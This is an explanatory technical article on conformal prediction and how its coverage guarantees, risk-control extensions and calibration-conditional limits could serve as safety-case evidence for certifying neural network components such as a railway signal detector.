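# Conformal prediction as evidence for certifying machine-learned components

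## Why certifiers want a guarantee on a model's uncertainty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers, which contains the true answer with a probability that the user chooses. It works with any model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, and needs only some labelled examples not used in training. It assumes that those examples and later cases are statistically interchangeable. The method grew out of machine-learning theory in the 1990s, and now interests engineers who want to put learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from training on data) into trains, cars and aircraft. Assessors must judge such a system safe before it carries passengers, and the evidence they are used to seeing is hard to produce for a neural network.

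On French high-speed railway lines, signals appear inside the driver's cab. Equipping the whole network that way would cost too much, so on secondary lines drivers still read the lights beside the track while watching everything else. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel et al., 2023) studies a camera system that could help them. A neural network draws a rectangular box around every signal it finds in each image. Later stages, described in the follow-up paper *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel et al., 2023), would check the box and then work out which signal it shows. A box that cuts off the bottom lamp could therefore cause problems in those stages, even though the network found the signal.

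### What assessors ask for

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, divides certification into three parts: deciding what requirements the system must meet, meeting them, and giving a third party procedures to confirm that the system meets them. European authorities certify the machinery that handles rail signalling and speed control. When *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) surveyed this machinery, all of it was deterministic and none of it used machine learning. This was also true of driverless metros, because they run in a controlled environment with purpose-built tracks and trains. A train that reads ordinary trackside signals does a job that has so far belonged to a human driver, and the white paper requires it to be at least as safe as current operation before it enters service.

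Developers often present their argument to the assessor as a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines this as evidence together with a defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The argument splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence to support it. Developers state assumptions alongside the claims that depend on them, and the argument holds only where those assumptions are true.

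Their worked example is a car's detector for stop signs. They start with the number of signs the car may miss per thousand miles, which one might set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. From that limit, the number of signs the car will meet, and the number of camera frames it gets of each, they derive a requirement for the detector. It must detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The probability of a false stop sign must also be below 1% in each frame. Assessors of perception systems therefore already work with probabilities, but it is difficult to justify such a figure for frames that nobody has filmed yet.

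### Where the usual evidence gives out

For ordinary software, engineers break a requirement into more detailed requirements, then a design, then lines of code, and a reviewer can trace these steps in both directions. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, and DO-178C, its counterpart for airborne software, both rely on this traceability. Neural networks lack it. A network's source code is effectively the training process and the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, the requirements document specifies neither.

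The same paper also gives non-deterministic behaviour as a reason, which is less convincing. A network with frozen weights will normally return the same box for the same image, so repeating a test is easy. The harder problem is that no requirement explains the value of a given weight, and nobody could specify in pixels what a signal half hidden by leaves looks like at dusk. Developers collect example images instead. The data set then serves as the detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues note, and anything it leaves out is also missing from the specification.

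One could try to prove the finished network correct. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites an early success by Katz and colleagues, who formally verified safety properties of a network built for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system. But the underlying problem is NP-complete, so computing time can rise steeply as networks grow, and the paper puts the limit of these methods at a few thousand neurons. Image detectors are far larger, and even with faster computers, proving one correct would require a formula for "there is a signal in this picture", which no one has. A formula can state what a collision-avoidance network must do because its inputs are a handful of measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft.

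*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none of them sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the objectives. Any evidence from conformal prediction would supplement these methods rather than replace them.

### Why the network's own confidence will not do

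A detector usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each box. The same weights produce the score and the box, and nothing in the training forces the score to match how often the detector is right, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, use a weather forecast to explain calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days in a year. The forecasts are roughly calibrated if it rains on 38 of those days (76%), but not if it rains on only 20 (40%). Anyone can run the same check on a neural network's past predictions, but a passing result gives no mathematical guarantee about future ones.

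Training a network to output intervals instead of single predictions does not guarantee that its stated uncertainty is accurate either. Bellotti and Zhao reproduce a comparison of methods for estimating bone age from medical images. The intervals from a network trained this way contained the true age at rates far from the stated confidence levels, while those from a conformal method stayed close to them.

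The railway detector's confidence score has a more basic problem. It concerns whether the box contains a signal at all, but the later stages also need to know whether the box contains the whole signal. Andéol and colleagues found that, of the signals the network detected in their test images, only 10.6% lay entirely inside the predicted box. That figure makes the boxes seem worse than they are, because the network came already trained on everyday photographs, its boxes are meant to fit closely, and a box that falls two pixels short on one side counts as a failure. Still, a designer who assumed that each of these boxes held the whole signal would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

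### A set with a stated chance of holding the truth

Conformal prediction outputs a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set can be a list of labels, an interval of numbers or, for the railway detector, a box with a margin around it. A diagnostic program might return "disease B or disease D" where an ordinary classifier would return "disease B". Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The miscoverage level, α, is the highest probability of a miss that the user will tolerate, so α = 0.1 requires coverage of at least 90%.

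The method uses a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples not used to train the model, to determine how large the sets must be. Each example gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output. In the railway study, the score measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one. The engineer chooses margins that would have been wide enough for all but roughly a fraction α of the calibration signals, then adds the same margins to every later predicted box without changing the network.

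Andéol and colleagues took 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines, using 700 for calibration and 395 for the final test. They asked for 90% coverage. In the test images, the enlarged boxes fully contained 89.4% of the detected signals when the margins were proportional to the size of the box, and 92.1% when the margins were a fixed number of pixels. With proportional margins, the guarantee required adding about a fifth of the box's width or height on three sides and 37% of its height on the fourth, which multiplied the average area by about 2.26. Whether the later stages can work with boxes that large is a separate question. The coverage figures also exclude every signal that the network failed to detect, because there was no box to enlarge.

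The guarantee depends on the calibration examples and the new example from the camera being exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived was equally probable. If each example were written on a card and the cards were shuffled, someone looking through them would have no reason to pick any one card as the new example. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives a similar illustration with lettered tiles in a bag.

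Independent draws from one fixed distribution always meet this condition, but it is slightly weaker than independence. Successive cards from a shuffled pack are not independent, since the ace of spades cannot turn up twice, but every order of the pack is equally likely. Conformal prediction needs only this symmetry, which makes the new example no more likely than any of the others to be the most unusual. If the calibration images all show dry summer days and the new one shows snow, the new image is easy to pick out and the argument no longer applies.

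### "Distribution-free" and "finite-sample"

The guarantee from conformal prediction is almost always described as distribution-free and finite-sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), explains both terms. The guarantee is distribution-free because it doesn't require the data to take a particular form, such as errors that follow a bell curve, and it holds however good or bad the model is. It is finite-sample because it holds for a calibration set of any size, whereas many statistical results are only approximate and become more accurate as the data grow. Both properties suit a certifier, who has a limited number of labelled images and no good reason to assume that errors follow a bell curve.

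The "distribution-free" guarantee still assumes exchangeability, which may be the assumption most open to doubt in service. The guarantee also does not make a poor model useful. A bad detector reaches 90% coverage by producing enormous boxes, and in the extreme case the prediction set includes every possible answer, so it is always correct but uninformative. Although the guarantee is "finite-sample", a handful of calibration images is not as good as a thousand, because with few images the coverage of the one predictor an engineer builds can be far from the target.

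The guaranteed probability also applies to the procedure, not to any single output. Shafer and Vovk explain that before any data arrive, it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the truth, but one may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. In a problem with two possible labels, for example, a valid method can sometimes return both, which is certainly right, and sometimes neither, which is certainly wrong, and still be right 95% of the time. If an assessor sees "90%" beside a particular box, the theorem therefore does not guarantee a 90% chance that this box is correct.

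### From 1998 to the present

The idea behind conformal prediction dates back to at least 1996, when Alexander Gammerman, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway in London, discussed confidence in individual predictions in a lecture, *Machine Learning* (posted online in 2025). In 1998 Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, in *Learning by Transduction* (posted online in 2013), attached a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a leading classifier of the time. They tested it on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data. Their own classifier made five mistakes in 100 and the ordinary machine made one, so they kept the ordinary machine's answers and added their confidence measure. Most users of the method today likewise add confidence measures to an existing model's predictions. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the version with a separate calibration set in 2002, which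 later made the method practical for neural networks that take too much computation to retrain for every new case. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Over the next two decades, many statisticians and machine-learning researchers took up the method, and its applications spread to drug discovery at AstraZeneca and election-night forecasts at the *Washington Post*. *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'*, by Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, introduces the Royal Society's 2026 theme issue on the subject. One of the issue's ten articles is about railways, but it covers forecasting train delays, not signals.

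A safety case for the signal detector would have to claim that the network detects the signals, that its boxes enclose them, that both remain true in winter and on lines nobody filmed, and that the train stops when it should. Conformal prediction provides a theorem about one quantity, the coverage of a prediction set, under one assumption about the data. Which of the safety case's claims can that guarantee support?

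## How split conformal prediction works and what it proves

Nearly everyone who applies conformal prediction to neural networks uses the split version, so named because the calibration set is kept separate from the training data. The proof of its coverage guarantee, given below, is short enough for an assessor to see which step uses which assumption.

### The algorithm

Let x stand for an input, such as an image, and y for a possible answer. The procedure has five steps:

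1. Train a model on the training data, or take a finished model from elsewhere.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when y fits the model's output for x badly.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
4. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
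5. For each new input x, output every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux (2023) point out in *PUNCC* that if the model in step 1 is already finished, nobody needs access to its training data. A train builder could therefore calibrate a network bought from a supplier. PUNCC is their Python library of conformal methods, which they present partly as a step towards certifying critical systems.

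As an invented example, suppose a camera system estimates the distance to the next signal. Engineers have measured the true distance on 19 occasions not used in training, and the score is the absolute error of the estimate. The sorted errors, in metres, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.5, 6.3, 7.4, 9.0 and 14.0.

For α = 0.1, k is (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 9.0 metres. If the network estimates 140 metres for a new signal, the prediction set is the interval from 131 to 149 metres. This interval would be the same if the largest error were 140 metres instead of 14.

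### Why the coverage holds

The network's estimate of the distance to the new signal is off by some unknown amount, which is the twentieth error. The interval contains the true distance exactly when this error is at most 9.0 metres.

We rank all 20 errors from smallest to largest and assume for the moment that no two are equal. If the 20 occasions are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places. The interval contains the truth if the new error is in one of the first 18 places, because it is then below the threshold. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

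The same argument works for any n. The new score is equally likely to hold any of n+1 ranks, and the set contains the true answer when the rank is k or lower, so the coverage is k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than 1. Dividing by n+1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The n+1 in the formula for k allows for the new example. Suppose the engineers had 20 errors and took the 18th, since 18 is 90% of 20. The new error would have 21 possible places, so the coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct formula gives the 19th error and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

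Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. In the extreme case, a score gives every answer the same value, so every answer is at the threshold and the set contains them all, which makes the coverage 100%. The lower bound still holds in this case, but the upper bound does not. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) say in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that classifiers, which choose from a limited list of labels, can need random tie-breaking to satisfy the upper bound, and that most users leave it out. An assessor cares mainly about the lower bound, but the upper bound is useful because it shows that the sets are not much larger than the chosen score requires. With 1,000 calibration examples and no ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 0.1 percentage points.

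The proof uses exchangeability only once, to establish that the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order. If all 19 measurements were taken on clear days and the train now runs into fog, the new error will tend to land in place 19 or 20, and the proof does not limit how often this happens.

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. If another network's errors were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and the new error would still be equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks.

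The proof requires that the calibration examples and the new one be treated the same way. If the engineers had trained the network on the 19 calibration examples, it would have fitted them, and its errors on them would probably be smaller than its error on a new signal. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives this as the reason that errors on training data make the threshold too low. Tuning the score until the calibration results look good can cause the same problem.

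Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, prove their version of the theorem with the training set held fixed, so the training data do not have to be exchangeable with the calibration examples and the new one. This is why Andéol and colleagues could use a detector trained on everyday photographs without losing the guarantee for railway signals. Because the training set is fixed, the guarantee also applies to the particular network under assessment, although it still averages over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn.

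### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k cannot be larger than n. This requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to 1 ≤ α(n+1), or

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For 90% coverage, the minimum is 9 examples. With 8, the formula gives ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. The largest of the eight is too low a threshold, because the new score falls at or below it with a probability of only 8/9, or 88.9%. The procedure therefore sets q to infinity and outputs every possible answer, which for the distance estimate is an interval of unlimited length.

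A 99% coverage target requires at least 99 calibration examples to rule out any answers, and a target of one miss in a million requires at least 999,999. At exactly the minimum, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single mislabelled image can determine the size of every prediction set. This severely limits what applying the theorem directly can provide for components whose requirements allow only very rare failures, and a better network doesn't change that.

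### A useless model with valid coverage

A guarantee that holds for any model and any score sounds suspicious. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a 2021 post on a statistics blog, Jessica compared it to the miller's daughter in Rumpelstiltskin having to spin straw into gold. She found it odd that the score had no formal requirements, and concluded that the usefulness of the result still depends heavily on the user's choices. Angelopoulos largely agreed in the comments, and suggested treating such methods as an "insurance policy" on top of a model's own uncertainty estimates.

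In the distance example, suppose signals come into view at anything from 20 to 400 metres, and a program that ignores the image and always answers "200 metres" replaces the network. If the 18th smallest of its 19 errors is 160 metres, every interval will run from 40 to 360 metres. These intervals satisfy the theorem as well as the earlier ones did, but they are too wide for a driver to use.

Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is random noise. Each label then enters the prediction set at random, often enough to reach the target coverage. With ten possible labels and α = 0.1, a typical set would hold about nine of them. A certifier who receives only a coverage figure therefore cannot tell a good detector from one whose scores are random, and also needs to know the size of the sets.

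### Scores for labels

A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The simplest score for a label y is

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the softmax value of y for the input x. The prediction set then contains every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q. This score tends to give the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it covers hard kinds of input too rarely and easy kinds more often than necessary.

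The trouble comes from applying one cut-off to every image. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, start instead from what one would do if the probabilities were correct. One would list the labels from most to least likely and add them up until the total reached 1 − α. Their method, which others call adaptive prediction sets, turns this running total into a score. If y is the k-th most likely label for x, then in its simplest form

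s(x, y) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

where p₁ is the largest softmax value, p₂ the next largest, and so on. Calibration replaces the total of 1 − α, which would be right only for correct probabilities, with a threshold q that makes up for the network's errors. For a new image, Angelopoulos and Bates add labels from the top of the list until the running total reaches q, and include the label that takes it there. That last label can make the set slightly larger than step 5 requires, but it prevents empty sets and can only raise coverage.

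The table shows invented outputs for three images of a railway signal. The cut-off for the softmax score is 0.40, and the threshold for the adaptive score is 0.95.

| Softmax values for red, yellow, green | Set from the softmax score | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | red | red |
| 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 | red | red, yellow |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | empty | red, yellow, green |

The network is very uncertain about the third image. The adaptive set reflects this by including all three labels, whereas the softmax score gives an empty set, which a later stage may not handle sensibly.

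Romano and colleagues' original adaptive score also subtracts a random fraction of y's own probability, to make the sets as small as possible. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 50%. The most likely label alone would give 60% coverage, so the randomised method outputs an empty set one time in six to bring coverage down to exactly 50%. A component that discards a correct answer at random would be hard to defend in a safety case, and leaving out the randomisation makes the sets only somewhat larger.

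Romano and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data with ten labels, measuring coverage in the worst-covered slice of the inputs. Given the true probabilities, the adaptive sets were slightly larger but kept their 90% coverage in that slice, while sets with a single cut-off fell well below it. With estimated probabilities, the adaptive sets' coverage in the worst slice was close to 90%, though no score can guarantee coverage for every input.

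### Intervals that widen where the errors are larger

The distance example uses the score |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the network's estimate, so every interval has the same width. But an error of 9 metres may be normal for a signal 300 metres away and unusually large for one 30 metres away. One remedy is to divide the error by σ(x), an estimate of how large errors usually are for inputs like x. The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wider where larger errors are expected. The railway study similarly made its margins proportional to the size of the predicted box.

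Conformalized quantile regression, introduced by Romano and colleagues in 2019, trains the network to output the ends of an interval from the start. For 90% coverage, the lower end l(x) estimates the value that the true distance falls below 5% of the time for such images, and the upper end u(x) estimates the value that it falls below 95% of the time. Engineers get these estimates by training with the pinball loss, which for the quantile γ and an estimate ŷ is

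γ(y − ŷ) if y is greater than ŷ, and (1 − γ)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

With γ = 0.95, an estimate one metre too low adds 0.95 to the loss, while an estimate one metre too high adds only 0.05. Training reduces the total loss by raising the estimate until about 5% of the true values lie above it.

On its own, such an interval can fall well short of 90% coverage, as Romano and colleagues found with neural networks. Calibration corrects it with the score

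s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}

which is the distance by which y lies outside the interval, or a negative number if y lies inside it. The final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the network outputs 130 to 145 metres and q is 2, the result is 128 to 147 metres. If the original intervals were too cautious, q is negative and they shrink.

In one simulation, where the noise varied with the input and the data contained outliers, the fixed-width method gave intervals of length 2.91. Scaling the intervals by an estimate of the error reduced the average length to 2.86, while conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 1.99. All three methods had coverage between 91% and 92%. The simulation was built to show varying noise, which favors conformalized quantile regression, but Romano and colleagues also report that it gave shorter intervals than competing methods across eleven standard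 datasets.

The basic method controls only the total rate of misses, so all of them could fall on one side of the interval. A train approaching a red signal may brake too late if the signal is nearer than the lower end of the interval, but it only stops early if the signal is farther than the upper end. Romano and colleagues prove that one can calibrate the two ends separately, each with its own miscoverage level. An engineer could then allow a miss rate of 1% on the near side and 9% on the far side, though the interval would be somewhat wider.

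### Why neural networks use the split version

Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this loss. For a new input x, it takes each candidate answer y in turn, adds the pair (x, y) to the labelled data as if it were true, and trains the model on all n+1 examples. It then scores each example and keeps y unless the score of (x, y) is among the largest. Training treats every example the same way, including the new one, so the rank argument works without a separate calibration set.

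Full conformal prediction requires one round of training for each candidate answer to each new input. A classifier with ten labels and a camera taking 25 images a second would need 250 rounds every second, and a numerical answer such as a distance has infinitely many candidates. Shortcuts exist for a few simple models, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the full method as computationally infeasible for deep networks. It would also be awkward to certify, because assessors expect to examine one fixed set of weights.

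The jackknife+ is a compromise for cases where data are scarce. It trains n models, each without one of the examples, and uses each model's error on the example it missed. CV+ needs less computation because it leaves out whole groups of examples, so it might need only ten models. Both methods use all the data for training and calibration, but their guarantees are weaker. For the jackknife+, Romano, Sesia and Candès prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a target of 90% guarantees only 80%. In their experiments, coverage was usually at or above 1 − α. A certifier who wants a proof of 90% would have to set α to 0.05 and accept larger prediction sets. The train would also have to carry several networks and run all of them on each image. The split version is the practical choice when the network is large and a few hundred images can be set aside for calibration.

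### From misses to other kinds of loss

Coverage counts every miss as equally bad, whether a box cuts off two pixels of a signal or half of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the count of misses with a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a box, the loss could be the fraction of the signal that lies outside the box.

The method has a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it increases, for example by widening the margins. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i at setting λ, and let B be the largest loss possible. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

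(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α

Adding B amounts to assuming that the new example has the worst possible loss. If no setting meets the condition, the rule uses the most cautious one. The rule guarantees that the expected loss on the new example is at most α.

The theorem assumes that the examples are exchangeable, that the loss never increases as λ increases, and that the loss is at most α at the largest, most cautious setting. The proof compares the setting the rule selects with λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 examples, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ*, but the rule never selects a smaller setting because it allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. Because the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new example at λ* equals the expected average loss over all n+1 examples, which is at most α. The loss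 never increases with λ, so the expected loss at the selected setting is also at most α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this method is the same as split conformal prediction. In the distance example, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most one miss among the 19 calibration errors. The smallest margin that meets this condition is 9.0 metres, as before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can become cancerous. A network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a polyp, and the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels that the output misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1 and tested on 781 others. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average loss was 0.0987. They also tested the rule on a collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of object, where the loss was the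 fraction of object types missed. The average loss there was 0.0996.

These averages are close to the target, but very different outcomes can have the same average. The average loss is 0.1 whether a model misses 10% of every polyp or outlines nine out of ten polyps perfectly and misses the other completely. An engineer who cares about completely missed polyps needs a loss that gives them extra weight.

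### Losses that can rise again

Many useful losses do not fall steadily. One example is the share of detections that are false alarms. As a detector becomes less strict, it reports more real objects and more false ones, so this share can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original rule can fail for such losses, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

The failure comes from searching among many settings. Imagine 1,000 settings, each with a true risk of 20% and independent losses, followed by one setting with no risk. The target is 10%, and there are 100 calibration examples. A bad setting passes the test if it has at most nine losses in the 100 examples, which happens about 0.2% of the time. With 1,000 bad settings, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The rule stops at the first setting that passes, so the expected loss is about 18%. This can't happen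 when losses fall steadily, because a more cautious setting is then never worse than an earlier one.

One remedy from the original paper is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This new loss never increases as the settings become more cautious, so the theorem applies again, but the outputs may become very cautious. Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this extra caution.

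*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases the guarantee on stability, or how little the choice of setting depends on any single example. Each of n+1 examples is left out in turn, the setting is chosen using the other n, and the losses on the left-out examples are averaged. A rule is β-stable if the expected value of this average is at most β higher than for a reference rule that sees all n+1 examples. If the reference rule keeps the risk at or below α − β, the β-stable rule keeps it at or below α. For losses that only fall, β is zero and the theorem reduces to the original one.

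This result covers a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, a case that matters for automation. Angelopoulos tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers given. The estimated β was 0.006, and accuracy was just under 90% without a correction and just over 90% with it. For false alarms in polyp images, β was about 0.00007, too small to matter. These values of β come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a guarantee for that estimate to future work. A safety case could therefore cite the theorem, but not yet a proof that the estimate of β, its main input, is correct.

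Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a correction that needs no such estimate. If the rule chooses among m settings, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n·log(2m)))

so an engineer can aim for α − D instead of α. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. The last setting on the list must also have a true risk no higher than the corrected target.

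They tested this on an object detector, with a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. The target was 0.33, with 2,500 calibration images. The uncorrected rule exceeded the target in about 48% of random divisions of the data. A method that controls an average may exceed it half the time, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The corrected rule exceeded the target in about 1% of divisions, with an average of 8.7 detections per image. The older remedy, which makes the loss fall steadily, exceeded it in about 2% but needed 12.6 detections per image. The proof does not cover the corrected rule's success here, because the measured risk at the last setting was about 0.32, above the corrected target of about 0.29 given by the formula.

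The correction also requires many examples when the tolerated risk is small. With 100 settings and B = 1, D is 0.056 for 1,000 examples and 0.018 for 10,000. An engineer who wants an expected loss of at most 0.01 would have to set a target below zero in both cases. With 100,000 examples, D falls to 0.0056 and the target is 0.0044. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess under this selection rule cannot in general shrink faster than √(log m / n), so a sharper analysis of the same rule would not reduce the need for so much data unless the loss has further structure.

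## What the stated probability refers to

The coverage theorem for split conformal prediction averages over the calibration set as well as the new example. In the distance example, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 measurements that the engineers might have taken, each followed by one new signal. But they took only one set, and they will build its threshold of 9.0 metres into every train and apply it to millions of images. If their 19 occasions happened to be easy ones, the threshold will be too low for as long as the product is in service.

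An assessor therefore needs to know the calibration-conditional coverage, which is the long-run coverage of the one predictor that was built, given its calibration set. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about hospitals. The average coverage across calibration sets would describe a hospital's experience only if the hospital kept recalibrating its model with fresh data, but in practice it would calibrate once, or rarely. A certified train component would probably be recalibrated even less often, since a new threshold could require a new approval.

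### How far one predictor can stray from the average

Suppose the calibration examples and all later ones are independent draws from one distribution, and the scores are continuous, so no two are equal. Let F(t) be the probability that a new example has a score of at most t. A predictor with threshold q then has coverage F(q). We don't know F, but we can still work out how F(q) varies between calibration sets.

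F converts a score to its percentile, so a score that exceeds 30% of all scores becomes 0.3. A randomly drawn score is equally likely to land at any percentile, so the n calibration scores become n random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Because the conversion preserves order and the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the coverage is the k-th smallest of these n numbers, whatever the model or data.

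For the k-th smallest number to land at c, one number must be at c, k−1 must be below it and n−k above it. The probability density at c is therefore proportional to c^(k−1) × (1−c)^(n−k). This is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, then k = n+1−l and the result is

calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l)

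The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), the same figure that the ranking argument gave. Its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1−α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

To find the chance of a particular shortfall, one can count. The coverage is below c when at most l−1 of the n random numbers are above c, so

P(coverage < c) = P(at most l−1 successes in n trials, each with probability 1−c)

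The table gives the results for a target of 90%.

| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Level that 5% of predictors fall below | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 74.1% | 19.7% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 84.7% | 6.0% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% | about one in a million |

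In the distance example, n is 19 and the distribution of coverage is Beta(18, 2). The threshold of 9.0 metres has a 42% chance of giving coverage below 90% and an 8% chance of giving less than 80%. Even with 999 examples, 49% of predictors have coverage below 90%, though very few fall short by more than two or three percentage points.

The derivation assumes independent draws, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Neighbouring frames of one video are not independent, so 999 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent examples. Ties between scores are less of a concern, since they can only make a shortfall less likely.

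### Two checks on real data

Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the human colon. They used 10,000 images for training and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images from the first part, and used the second to measure the coverage each set produced against a target of 90%.

Average coverage across calibration sets was above 90% at every size, as the theorem requires. But with 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts. The threshold in this case is the largest of the 10 scores, so coverage is below 85% only if all 10 scores are below the 85th percentile of the score distribution. The probability of that is 0.85^10, or 0.197.

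For 50 images, the same formula predicts that 11% of calibrations fall below 85%, and for 200 images about 1.5%. This roughly agrees with Kladny and colleagues, who report that the problem disappears at 200. Their experiment mainly confirms the mathematics, and an engineer who trusts the assumption of independent draws could have calculated the 19% from the formula. The experiment is still useful evidence, because a user who has read only that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size would not expect one calibration in five to fall so far short.

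An older experiment used a larger calibration set. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, which first appeared in 2012, Vovk (2018) applied split conformal prediction to a spam filter, with 999 calibration messages, 1,000 test messages and a permitted error rate of 5%. Over eight random divisions of the data, the test error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%.

The calibration set accounts for only part of this range. With these numbers, calibration gives the true error rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Measuring that rate on only 1,000 messages introduces sampling error of about the same size, which brings the combined standard deviation to just under one point. A result of 7.7% is still somewhat high, and Vovk notes that other random divisions usually gave fewer errors. An assessor who sees a test result of 88% against a target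 of 90% should make the same calculation before concluding that something is wrong.

### Choosing a threshold for a stated confidence

Since the distribution of coverage is known, an engineer can raise the threshold until a shortfall becomes unlikely. Vovk's version of the guarantee has two levels of probability. The inner level is the coverage of the finished predictor, which should be at least 1−E. The outer level is the confidence 1−δ, the proportion of calibration sets that lead to a predictor this good:

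P(coverage ≥ 1−E) ≥ 1−δ

Vovk proves that split conformal prediction with a working miscoverage level α satisfies this whenever

P(at most ⌊α(n+1)⌋−1 successes in n trials, each with probability E) ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the previous formula's chance of a shortfall, with c = 1−E. For continuous scores the condition is also necessary, so no weaker condition is enough for this method.

To set the threshold, the engineer calculates j, the number of calibration scores that may lie above it. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, E is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so j is the largest number for which the probability of at most j successes in n trials, each with success probability 0.1, is no more than 0.05. The threshold is then the score in position n−j.

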